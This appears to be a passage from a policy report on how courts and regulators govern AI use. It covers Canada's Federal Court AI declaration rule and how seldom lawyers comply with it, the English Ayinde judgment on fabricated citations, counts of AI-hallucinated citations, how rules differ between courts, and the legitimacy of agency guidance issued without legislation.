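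Doctors outside the programme have already challenged the renewal pilot, which the company, the AI office and the state's professional licensing division agreed. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and officials replied the next day, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Objections from people with no stake in a participant's success are a sensible protection against the capture that Allen describes, but these came three months after the state had signed the agreement. The department insists that an agreement is not an endorsement of the company's technology, but investors may treat it as one if they behave as they seem to have done in Britain.

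Neither prescribing pilot can yet be linked to a changed rule. Doctronic's 12-month pilot is not quite over, and Nolla's is two months old. The office says its findings shape the terms it negotiates with later participants, so experience with renewals may have influenced the acne agreement, but the differences between the two agreements' stages don't show whether it did. Other states could judge much better whether to copy the rules if they knew how many prescriptions doctors corrected at each stage and what error rate would have made the state go back to checking every one.

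## Whether people follow AI guidance

A company in Utah's sandbox has signed an agreement, and doctors check its prescriptions, so the state can tell whether it complies. A court that posts an AI notice on its website has no such arrangement with the thousands of people who file documents there. If most of them ignore the notice, the court can't learn whether the requirement would have worked. The best-documented example of this problem is Canada's Federal Court.

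### Canada's missing declarations

In November 2023 the Canadian Bar Association objected to a draft of the Federal Court's AI rules. According to Law360, the association shared Grossman, Grimm and Brown's main objections to the American orders. It also expected an AI declaration to affect how judges treated a document, and asked for a wider and longer consultation.

The court issued its notice on 20 December, less than four weeks after the association's letter. The chief justice's office replied that the court had consulted experts and stakeholders, and that the association had criticised an outdated draft. The published notice was milder. People had to declare AI only if it had created new content, and one sentence at the start of the document was enough. The bar therefore got much of the substance it wanted, but not the longer consultation.

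The Federal Court narrowed its duty to declare AI use again on 7 May 2024, in response to issues raised by its own AI working group, according to E-TIPS Newsletter's *humans update federal court practice notice regarding use of ai*. The court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". Lawyers need not declare AI that only suggested changes to a human's draft, if a person then considered the changes and made them by hand. They can limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. The court also promised not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration in itself.

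By the autumn the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. On 1 November it posted two YouTube videos in which judges explained the duty to declare AI use (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). Justice Alan Diner said the court expected 24,000 cases that year and knew that more than two had involved AI. He advised people to ask whether AI was doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. On this test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare that use, even after checking that every case is real.

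The notice exempts AI that only provides "recommendations" on a human's draft, so a careful lawyer who read only the notice could have concluded that a checked list of genuine cases needed no declaration.

The English video had just over 400 views three days after the court posted it. Chief Justice Paul Crampton counted "only three or four" declarations in almost 28,000 filings in 2024, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. Diner had already counted two, so the videos could have led to only one or two more by the end of the year.

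On 20 June 2025 the Federal Court of Canada amended its general practice guidelines to warn that people who ignored the AI notice could have to pay costs or explain why the court should not hold them in contempt, according to Reingold and Burns (2025), in *AI in Canada*. The $100 order against the lawyer in *Hussein* followed that summer. The lawyer had used Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration practitioners, which invented two cases and cited a real one for something it did not decide. The court pointed out that the lawyer never mentioned the practice direction when arguing about costs, so he may still not have read it. Choi, who represented himself, knew about it but made no declaration even after admitting that he had used AI.

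That October Crampton, who was about to retire, told Law360 Canada that it was "disconcerting" how few lawyers declared their use of AI. He said that when conference speakers ask who uses it, more than half the room raise their hands. The penalties grew in 2026, in the fisheries organisation's case, but the requirement seems to have stayed the same. The Federal Court's AI page, which carries its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still refers people to the 2024 notice and the video.

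### What the count can show

Crampton gave three possible explanations for the low number of declarations: people were not using AI to draft, did not know about the requirement, or were deliberately ignoring it. The count cannot distinguish between them, because it depends on both how many filings contained AI-generated text and how many of those filers declared it. If the court received four declarations in 28,000 filings, for example, it could be that few filers used AI, or that many did and few declared it.

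| Filings with AI-generated text | Share of them with a declaration |
|---|---|
| 8 (0.03%) | 50% |
| 280 (1%) | 1.4% |
| 2,800 (10%) | 0.14% |
| 14,000 (50%) | 0.03% |

The show of hands does not settle which row is right, because lawyers who attend talks about AI are probably keener on it than other lawyers, and someone can use AI at work every day without putting its text in a court document.

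American data make the first row very unlikely. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers had filed in US federal courts for wording typical of AI drafting. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored highly. With that baseline subtracted, 13.9% of the later complaints that did not use a standard court form looked AI-drafted. The figure covers a different country and only two categories of case, so it can't be applied directly to Canada. But even a tenth of that rate would mean about 390 Canadian filings with AI-generated text, and four declarations would then be about 1% compliance.

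The low count is therefore useful feedback, even though it is weak evidence of how many people used AI. A declaration is meant to warn the judge and the opponent to check a document more carefully, and in 2024 they received almost no warnings. But the court can't choose a remedy from the count alone, because each of Crampton's explanations, and the possibility that the wording confused people, calls for a different one. If people don't know about the rule, the court can put the question on its filing form. If they misunderstand it, the notice needs Diner's examples. Penalties make sense mainly for people who know the rule and break it.

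The court tried publicity first and then penalties, but lawyers still have little incentive to declare AI use. The court has promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, but declaring still invites opponents to search for mistakes. Crampton said that one aim of the declaration was for the other side to "maybe pay more attention" to the citations and evidence. A lawyer who checks the work and doesn't declare AI use is unlikely to be caught. In both *Hussein* and Choi's case, the undeclared use came to light because of invented authorities.

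Requiring every filer to say whether they used AI would remove some of the ambiguity. In the Canadian court, a document without a declaration may come from someone who did not use AI or from someone who ignored the rule. The US Fifth Circuit considered and dropped a certificate that would have required a statement from everyone. Lawyers who wanted to hide their use would have had to lie to the court, which is riskier than leaving out a sentence. The drawback of such a requirement is that it adds a statement to every filing, including the many that involve no AI.

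### *Ayinde* and the limits of warnings

By 2025 English lawyers had plenty of guidance on AI but no duty to declare that they had used it. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided on 6 June 2025, two senior judges considered two cases in which lawyers had put false authorities before a court.

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey, a London council, to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need for housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the citation number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to house him during the review, although the statute only allows it to.

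The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. The law centre representing Ayinde sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. In April a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for legal research. The evening before the High Court hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The court said she had given no coherent explanation.

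The other case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations his side put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

The High Court explained its powers in the judgment. It can make lawyers pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, and it expects to refer those who file false citations to their regulator. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but the lawyer must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Someone who deliberately files false material to interfere with justice may also commit a crime with a maximum sentence of life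 imprisonment. The judges said public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response.

The judges found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against Ayinde's barrister. They reasoned that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They chose not to proceed, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered. They referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators.

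The judgment quotes warnings about AI that the regulators of solicitors and barristers published in late 2023, and one that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, published in January 2024. The judges concluded that such guidance "on its own is insufficient" and that more had to be done to ensure that lawyers followed it. They told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical steps, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had.

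Two cases that went wrong cannot show how many lawyers read the guidance and checked their citations as a result, but they suggest that warnings are not always enough. Ayinde's barrister told the court that she already knew AI was not a reliable source, so another warning would probably not have helped. A colleague who looked up the citations would have found the problem in minutes. The law centre had not been checking its barristers' citations, but its staff now have instructions to do so.

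Mistakes continued after the judgment. In November 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor was in the news for citing an invented case in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the newspaper understood the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. A duty to declare AI use would help little here, because people who copy from a page of search results may not think they are using AI.

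### Counting the fabricated citations

The Fifth Circuit (2026) complained in February that fabricated citations had become a bigger problem "despite numerous news stories", training sessions and pleas from judges. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, made a similar point about standing orders and ethics opinions. Both drew on the database that Damien Charlotin has kept since 2025. It listed 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). An updated text of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives the figure for April 2026.

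| Date | Cases in the database | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | about 90 |
| April 2026 | 1,345 | about 150 to 190 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | about 130 to 145 |

The April total included 803 cases involving litigants in person (60%), 509 involving lawyers (38%) and 16 involving judges. By November the lawyers' share was roughly a third.

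The growth shows that warnings have not stopped the problem, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because AI use grew at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people a year use AI to prepare filings for a court, and 2% of them cite an invented case, which makes 20 bad filings. The court then issues guidance that halves the error rate to 1%. If 3,000 filers now use AI, there will be 30 bad filings.

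AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study contained markedly more citations than the others, so even at the same error rate per citation, more of them would cite at least one false case. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that newer models produce more citations per document and cite less familiar cases.

Detection has improved as well. Opposing lawyers now have a financial reason to look for fake cases, because judges have begun to make the side that cited them pay for the search. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that found fake citations in their filing. According to eDiscovery Today, better detection probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should also have turned up many more cases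 from 2023 and 2024. But few people have reason to go back and check the citations in a finished case.

Reporting also affects the total. Robert reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Charlotin has received a lot of press attention, which probably brings in more referrals. The database still depends heavily on him, and he told Bloomberg Law that keeping it up was "really starting to feel a bit too much". If he spends less time on it, the count will rise more slowly even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same.

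The fall in quarterly numbers during 2026 needs the same caution. Charlotin's four quarterly figures for the year add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 690 entries in mid-December 2025. Even at the pace of the busiest quarter of 2026, about five cases a day, the last two weeks of December would account for only about 75 of the 254 extra cases. Most of the rest must be older cases that he found later. He has had almost eight months to find late cases from the first quarter of 2026 and less than two for the third, so some of the apparent drop from 462 to 376 may disappear.

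Researchers also disagree about Charlotin's explanation for the drop, that AI models have improved. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites tests of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. The Princeton researchers put the rate for GPT-5.1 at 6.57%, higher than an earlier model's. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so its latest models may do better.

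### Litigants in person

Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64 of 100 British entries as litigants in person (people without lawyers) and 18 as lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. These counts don't by themselves show that litigants in person are more careless. Almost half the entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people represent themselves. Lee, a barrister, warns that the figures do not establish how often different groups make mistakes. The collection also includes suspected and disputed cases.

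Cohen-Sasson found that the share of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. The share had been almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year. The result held after Cohen-Sasson controlled for the pandemic, the district and the type of case, though the timing does not prove that AI caused the increase.

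Complaints flagged for AI use were more likely than unflagged ones to come from people who had not appeared in the data before, and they were dismissed more often (61.1% versus 53.6%). First-time filers are the least likely to have read a court's practice directions, so guidance on a court website may miss the group whose use of AI is growing.

People who have read the guidance may still not know how to follow it. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), litigants in person lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. The appendix to *Ayinde* describes a British taxpayer, Mrs Harber, who gave a tribunal nine decisions that did not exist. When the tribunal questioned them, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had never heard of the free public websites that publish judgments. An instruction to "verify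 all citations" would have meant little to her without a link and an example.

Official advice on how to check can also be wrong. In another tax case in the appendix, a tribunal suggested that litigants ask the AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court disagreed that this would materially reduce the risk and said the critical safeguard was to compare the output with an authoritative source.

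Penalties may do less to change the behaviour of litigants in person, because judges tend to be lenient with them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges dealt with false AI material in at least 13 cases over a year, six of them involving litigants in person, and did not impose big fines on the non-lawyers. This leniency seems fair to people who did not know better, but most of them will be in court only once, so a warning comes too late to improve what they file.

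### The study nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to compare the accuracy of filings before and after a court issued AI guidance, with other courts as a control. Cohen-Sasson instead compares the periods before and after ChatGPT. Researchers could use the same public court records to study the effect of guidance, because American judges issued their orders at different times and many issued none.

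Researchers could take filings from courts that issued an order and courts that did not, check the citations by computer, and compare how the share of filings with a fabricated citation changed. Suppose that share rose from 0.4% to 0.6% in courts with an order and from 0.4% to 0.9% in the others. The problem would have grown in both groups, but the orders would be associated with a rise 0.3 percentage points smaller. Charlotin's database contains only the bad filings that judges wrote about, so it cannot be used to calculate these shares.

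The researchers would need a large enough sample, and they would also have to account for the fact that judges often act after a bad experience. A court that issues an order just after an unusual run of fake citations would probably see fewer the next year anyway, and researchers could mistake that drop for an effect of the order. They could reduce this problem by looking at several years of filings before each order, or by comparing judges in the same courthouse. A court about to issue its first notice could reduce it further by sampling its filings now and introducing the notice in some divisions a few months before the others.

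## Whether differences between courts help or harm

A study like that is possible only because courts have different rules about AI. Lawyers mostly find the differences a nuisance, while supporters of experimentalist governance see them as a chance to learn which rules work.

### Four approaches

Some courts only urge caution, while others require people to disclose their use of AI, certify that a person has checked the document, or avoid AI for certain purposes.

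Canada has the fullest national count of court AI policies. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found in July that 82 of the 249 had an AI policy for the people appearing before them. Nineteen require disclosure and six prohibit some use of AI.

The nearest American equivalent is an appendix to the 2025 *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* of New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It lists 90 rules, orders and guidelines, 85 of them American, from a tracker last updated in June 2025. The committee used an AI tool to classify them and warns that mistakes are possible. The classification is inconsistent in at least one case, because a county court in Ohio and a federal judge in Texas ask for nearly the same certificate, but the appendix classifies only the Texas one as disclosure.

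| Approach | What people filing documents must do | Examples | Canadian bodies (of 249) | Entries in the New York study (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Check AI output, and usually say nothing unless the court asks | Alberta, New Zealand, Singapore | Largest group | 19 |
| Disclosure | Say that they used AI | Manitoba, Northern District of Texas | 19 | 61 |
| Certification | Confirm that a person checked the text or its authorities | Ontario, Nebraska's federal court | No separate figure | 43 |
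| Restriction | Avoid AI for some or all purposes | Jamaica, one federal judge in northern Ohio | 6 | 6 |

An entry can appear in more than one row, and many American orders require both disclosure and certification. Seven of the 90 fit none of the categories, some because they deal with something else, such as judges' own use of AI. The two sixes also mean different things, since the American entries mostly ban AI from drafting, while none of the Canadian bodies bans it for legal research.

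Disclosure requirements look much more common in the American list, partly because the two counts cover different groups. Macintosh Zheng included bodies with no policy, while the tracker lists only courts and judges that have issued something. Among Canadian bodies with a policy, 23% require disclosure, compared with 68% of the entries in the New York study. Judges acting alone also seem more likely to require it. Of the 55 entries the study labels as standing orders, 43 require disclosure, compared with 13 of the 26 court-wide rules and policies. Some of the standing orders cover a whole court, so the comparison is rough.

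The same range appears internationally. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, courts in Singapore, New Zealand and the Caribbean generally expect people to disclose AI use only if a judge asks. Jamaica's Supreme Court went much further in September 2025, when it prohibited AI for affidavits, witness statements and expert reports and required a declaration for other uses, according to a worldwide list kept by Eperoto, a legal technology company.

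American judges began issuing standing orders on AI in May 2023. That August, Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) counted four judges with such orders. By February 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had issued a total of 23 orders, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Only a handful of federal judges added orders or guidelines in the first half of 2025 (Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*). Most federal judges therefore have no order, which makes it easier for a lawyer to forget to look for one.

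### One brief in several courts

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for relevant cases, reads every one and writes the brief without AI. The lawyer's duty depends on where the lawyer files the brief. The rules below come from the New York study, except for Judge Broderick's order, which Ropes & Gray describes.

| Court or judge | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|
| Western District of North Carolina | Certify that no AI helped with the research, apart from AI built into four named legal databases. This lawyer cannot truthfully do so. |
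| Northern District of Texas | Probably disclose it on the first page. A brief without a disclosure certifies that the lawyer used no generative AI. |
| Hawaii's federal court, general order | Nothing, if all the sources are on Westlaw, Lexis or a similar service |
| Hawaii's federal court, Judge Kobayashi | Disclose the use and name the tool |
| Cook County, Illinois, mortgage section, one standing order | Disclose it, because research counts as use |
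| Same section of the same court, another standing order | Nothing |
| Southern District of New York, Judge Broderick | Possibly nothing, because the order seems to exempt research |

Lawyers from other districts could break the Texas rule by accident. In most courts, a lawyer who doesn't mention AI has made no statement about it, but in northern Texas the omission could be a false certification that no AI was used. Judge John Kane in Colorado requires a certificate with certain motions whether or not the filer used AI. He says the court will strike filings that lack it, so even a lawyer who never uses AI could have a motion struck.

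Courts that require the same sentence in filings differ on where it must go. Canada's Federal Court requires it in the first paragraph, one Cook County judge in the caption, several federal judges in Los Angeles in a separate declaration, and a New York domestic violence court at the end. These differences take up lawyers' time, and courts can learn very little from them about preventing fabricated citations.

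The wording of the orders also causes trouble. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. Judge Christopher Boyko's ban on AI in his northern Ohio court exempts search engines such as Google and Bing, which can now put AI-written answers above their ordinary results. A lawyer who copied an invented case from one of those answers would arguably have obeyed the ban.

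Paul Grimm, the retired judge who co-wrote the 2023 article against AI declarations, told Law360 that lawyers who work in several courts are more likely to make mistakes when the courts' orders on AI differ. Large firms can pay someone to track the orders. Ropes & Gray (2026) has run a tracker of them since January 2024, and in May 2026 it added search and filters so that lawyers could find a particular judge's policy faster. Sole practitioners can use such a tool, but they have to know it exists and check it before each filing.

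Judges copy one another, so the burden is smaller than it would be if all 90 entries differed. Judge Kobayashi's order in Hawaii has the same text as those of two federal judges in Oklahoma, and four of the California entries are almost identical. Developers might choose an EU sandbox for its rules, but people bringing cases seem unlikely to choose a court for its AI rules, because jurisdiction and the merits matter far more to them.

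### Litigants in person

Someone without a lawyer can face several sets of rules on AI. In British Columbia, a person with a workplace injury, a dispute with neighbours in a block of flats and a complaint about a doctor could appear before three tribunals. The workers' compensation tribunal said in a 2026 decision, quoted by the technology lawyer Sookman (2026), that it did not prohibit the use of AI. The tribunal for disputes between neighbours bars evidence that AI created or altered. The board that reviews complaints about health professionals forbids putting any part of the record into an AI tool.

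Sookman argues that many people who represent themselves do not know the rules or understand how unreliable AI can be, yet courts hold them to the same standard as lawyers. In *Okogun*, a 2026 immigration case, a man representing himself cited a case that did not exist and told the judge he had used AI. Canada's Federal Court held that its AI notice applied to him as it would to a lawyer.

Some rules are impossible for litigants in person to follow. A state court covering five counties in west Texas requires anyone who uses AI for legal research or drafting to certify that a lawyer licensed in Texas has checked the results. The order expressly applies to people without lawyers, so it is in effect a ban for anyone who cannot afford one, although the judge presumably had lawyers in mind when writing the requirement. The federal court for eastern Texas only warns litigants in person that AI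 can be wrong and tells them to check its output themselves.

Penalties also vary. Judges are usually lenient with people who represent themselves, but New York's committee cites a Missouri court that dismissed one man's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000.

More people will need to find these rules as AI use spreads. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 American federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. It also says there seems to be no research on whether litigants in person can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

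The New York committee is considering putting AI guidance into the written information that people representing themselves receive when a case starts. This would reach people who would never search a judge's web page. Canada's Social Security Tribunal already explains, in plain language, how to look up a case and that a case may not exist if nobody can find it.

### When the rule changes

Rules can also change while someone is preparing a document. Most of the orders in the New York study apply when a person files, so the document must follow the version in force that day, even if it was written under an earlier one.

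The effect of differences between courts depends on the type of rule. Adding a disclosure takes a minute, and a new certificate means rechecking citations, which the lawyer should have done anyway. Other requirements cannot be met late. Two orders from northern California require lawyers to keep a record of every prompt they give an AI tool, so a lawyer who has already deleted the chat cannot comply. A witness in New South Wales who used a chatbot to polish an affidavit in January 2025 could not truthfully make the statement the court required from February.

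American plaintiffs face a similar problem even when no rule changes. A federal court usually assigns a judge only after the complaint is filed, so plaintiffs write it without knowing whose standing order will apply. A federal rule at least bars judges from penalising anyone who had no actual notice of such an order.

It is less clear how these orders apply to documents already on file. The west Texas order took effect immediately in all pending cases, and requires the certificate before anyone uses AI-generated information in "a court submission or proceeding". On a literal reading, a litigant who had filed a brief containing such information before the order, and relied on it at a later hearing, would need to certify it then. The bankruptcy court for western Oklahoma handled this better. Its chief judge signed an AI order in July 2023 but applied it only to documents filed from 1 September,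 which gave people several weeks to finish drafts already under way.

People can also follow a rule that no longer exists. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew an AI order almost a year after issuing it because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The New York study still listed an order that appears to be his, adopted in May 2023 and revised in January 2024. Anyone relying on that list would have made a disclosure the judge no longer wanted. An unneeded disclosure does little harm, but someone who missed a current order because a list was out of date could lose a motion.

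### Variation as an experiment

Experimentalists reply that nobody knows which rule works best, so a single rule would impose one guess on everyone, while different rules let courts find out. Fuentes could drop a requirement that seemed pointless without first having to persuade a national committee. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal judge, argues in *Between hype and fear* that compulsory disclosure or certification does not necessarily make filings more reliable, which is why she has not issued a standing order. Judge Kane, in the same court, requires certification. One of them may be wrong, and with both approaches in use it should be possible to learn which.

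This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on someone collecting the results. The New York study records whether each order requires disclosure or certification, but not how the accuracy of filings changed afterwards. Macintosh Zheng recommends combining disclosure, a promise not to hold it against anyone, and practical teaching. These ideas are sensible, but they rest on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has counted errors under each policy.

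Macintosh Zheng nonetheless tracks both the policies and the number of Canadian decisions that flag fictitious citations, which rose from 111 in March 2026 to 186 by early July. Matching the decisions to the policies would show whether bodies that require disclosure flag fewer fictitious citations. Because the count includes only errors that somebody noticed, the comparison could suggest where to look but could not settle which policy works.

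In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's working group took "a very brief look" at other countries, with examples from Texas, Pennsylvania, Singapore and New South Wales. It found no clear consensus and decided that a full review would therefore not be the best use of its limited resources. An experimentalist would conclude the opposite, because comparing courts is most informative when they disagree. But the group probably lost little, because without published error rates a review could have compared only the texts of the guidance, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission had already done much of that.

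The earlier example of a court notice assumed that one filing in 1,000 contained a false authority. Even if such errors were 20 times as common, a sizeable sample might not settle which rule works. Suppose researchers check 1,000 filings from a court that only urges caution and 1,000 from a court that requires a certificate. They find fabricated citations in 20 of the first group (2%) and 10 of the second (1%). The certificate appears to have halved the problem. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample, is

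√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0054,

or 0.54 percentage points. The gap is one point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 2.06 points. It just includes zero, which means the certificate might have made no difference. If the true rates really were 2% and 1%, samples of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. The researchers would need about 2,300 filings under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting it.

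Judges who use the same text could pool their filings to reach that number. So although copying reduces the variety of rules, it makes each remaining rule easier to test.

Many American federal courts assign cases to judges at random, an advantage that a comparison of two countries lacks. In eastern Pennsylvania, some judges require disclosure of AI use and a certificate, while another judge's order only reminds people to comply with the existing rules. With random assignment, the filings in the two groups should be alike apart from the judge. The judges may differ in other ways, so researchers would want several on each side. They would also have to leave out the complaints, which plaintiffs write before they know the judge.

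Because nobody is running such a study, the case for tolerating differences between courts is weaker. The differences burden lawyers and litigants now without producing the benefit a study could provide, so a court that does not intend to measure anything would do better to copy its neighbour's rule.

### Efforts at common rules

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, wrote guidelines for courts in response to the "rapid, uneven adoption" of AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*. It consulted on a draft with 13 principles in 2024. The final version has 15 and is meant as a benchmark for national and regional standards. UNESCO launched it on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body, adopted its own *Guidelines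 on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) on 4 and 5 December.

UNESCO's guidelines mainly cover how judges and court organisations use AI, so they will not do much for a lawyer filing in several courts. They can influence national rules on court use of AI, as in Colombia, which based its guidelines on UNESCO's draft. Colombia requires judges and staff to disclose how they used AI in decisions, while New Zealand's guidelines do not require judges to disclose it. In the United States, each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy on AI use, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

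Common rules for people who file documents have come from individual provinces and states. Ontario's certificate is part of its binding rules of civil procedure. In 2025, Queensland's Supreme Court, District Court and civil tribunal issued matching practice directions within four weeks of each other. The directions require a named person to take responsibility for the accuracy of references, which avoids most arguments about what counts as AI.

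A statewide policy does not ensure consistent rules if judges can ignore it, as Illinois shows. Under a state Supreme Court policy that took effect in January 2025, courts should not require people to disclose AI use in a pleading. The New York study, whose source was updated that June, still included several Cook County orders requiring disclosure. The judges may have kept the orders deliberately, or nobody may have removed the old pages. Either way, a litigant who found both the policy and one of these orders would not know which to follow.

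Agreement can also emerge without anyone imposing it. Martin McGee, a judge in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, revised a 2024 order on AI, effective 5 December 2025. According to RAILS (2026), the network behind the tracker that New York used, people must now disclose AI that creates, alters or analyses evidence, but not AI used for research or drafting. The English working group proposed a similar division two months later.

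New York's committee tried to avoid the patchwork of rules found in the federal courts without overriding its judges. Under its proposal, open for comment until 29 December 2025, judges should not ban generative AI in court papers or require filers to disclose its use. Judges may still write their own rules, but the committee encourages them to use a model text, under which anyone who signs a document certifies that they have checked it for fabricated material.

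Letting judges depart from a model text could produce useful evidence if the court administration sampled filings under the model and under each judge's departure from it. Lawyers would have one text and a short list of exceptions to learn, and each exception would test whether the model could be improved.

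## Whether guidance without legislation is legitimate

A court can adopt a model text on AI, or depart from one, without a legislative vote. Whether that is acceptable depends on who had a say in the text, whether the drafters worked openly and gave reasons, and whether the text has good results. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy, and a document can have one without the others. For example, a judge who writes a notice without consulting anyone may still halve the number of fabricated citations. Good results don't show that the people burdened by the guidance had a chance to object, although defenders of fast guidance sometimes cite results in reply to complaints about consultation.

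### Guidance that companies feel bound to follow

American law lets agencies skip public consultation on guidance because, in theory, nobody has to obey it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish most binding rules in draft and consider the public's comments, but it exempts documents that only interpret the law or announce a policy. Agencies use this exemption heavily. By various estimates, an agency's guidance can be 20, 40 or 200 times as long as its regulations.

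*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* investigates whether companies really feel free to ignore these documents. For the paper, Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in 2016 and 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. About a quarter were career officials, 48% worked in industry, 19% worked for nongovernmental organisations or unions, and the rest fitted none of these groups. Their expertise covered eight fields of regulation, including the environment, medicines, aviation and banking. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 were former officials.

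Parrillo found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. A company that needs an agency's approval to sell a product has a strong reason to do what the agency suggests. Companies also want good relations with officials they will deal with for years, and some of their own staff push for compliance. Even a company that would win an enforcement case may not want to pay for one. The pressure was weaker on smaller employers under workplace safety law and on businesses that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices for unfair treatment of consumers. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI reads medical scans has much more reason to follow FDA guidance than a companion chatbot maker has to follow FTC guidance.

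Parrillo found little bad faith in agencies' use of guidance, although an influential 1992 article by the law professor Robert Anthony had accused them of deliberately using it to coerce people. Most of the pressure to follow guidance comes from statutes Congress wrote, such as those that require approval in advance. Officials often refuse exceptions because other companies, campaigners and Congress expect consistency, and because assessing each request takes staff time.

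Parrillo found interviewees by starting with a well-connected group and asking each person to suggest others. This is a sensible way to learn how pressure to follow guidance arises, but it cannot show what share of guidance creates that pressure. The sample also includes few representatives of the patients, workers and consumers whom regulation protects.

In *Guidance Documents and Regulatory Beneficiaries*, Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the people regulation is meant to protect lose out when an agency uses guidance in place of a binding rule. They lose the right to comment on a draft, and they usually find it harder to challenge the result in court. A manufacturer that thinks guidance is too strict can depart from it and defend the decision if the agency takes action. A patient who thinks the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical software is too lenient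 cannot challenge it this way, because it gives patients no instructions to depart from.

Mendelson's argument is strongest where the agency could realistically have made a binding rule. If the alternative is years without any rule, the people a rule would protect may prefer guidance now. But an agency can remove guidance as easily as it issued it, as the EEOC did in 2025 with its documents on AI hiring tools.

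The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency can reverse its interpretation of a regulation without seeking public comment. In 2006 the Labor Department had told lenders that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay. In 2010 it told them the opposite, and it did not seek public comment either time. The lenders' association challenged the reversal under a doctrine of the federal appeals court in Washington, which required public comment before an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The justices unanimously rejected that doctrine. They reasoned that because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require comment when an agency first issues an interpretation, it does not require comment when the agency changes one.

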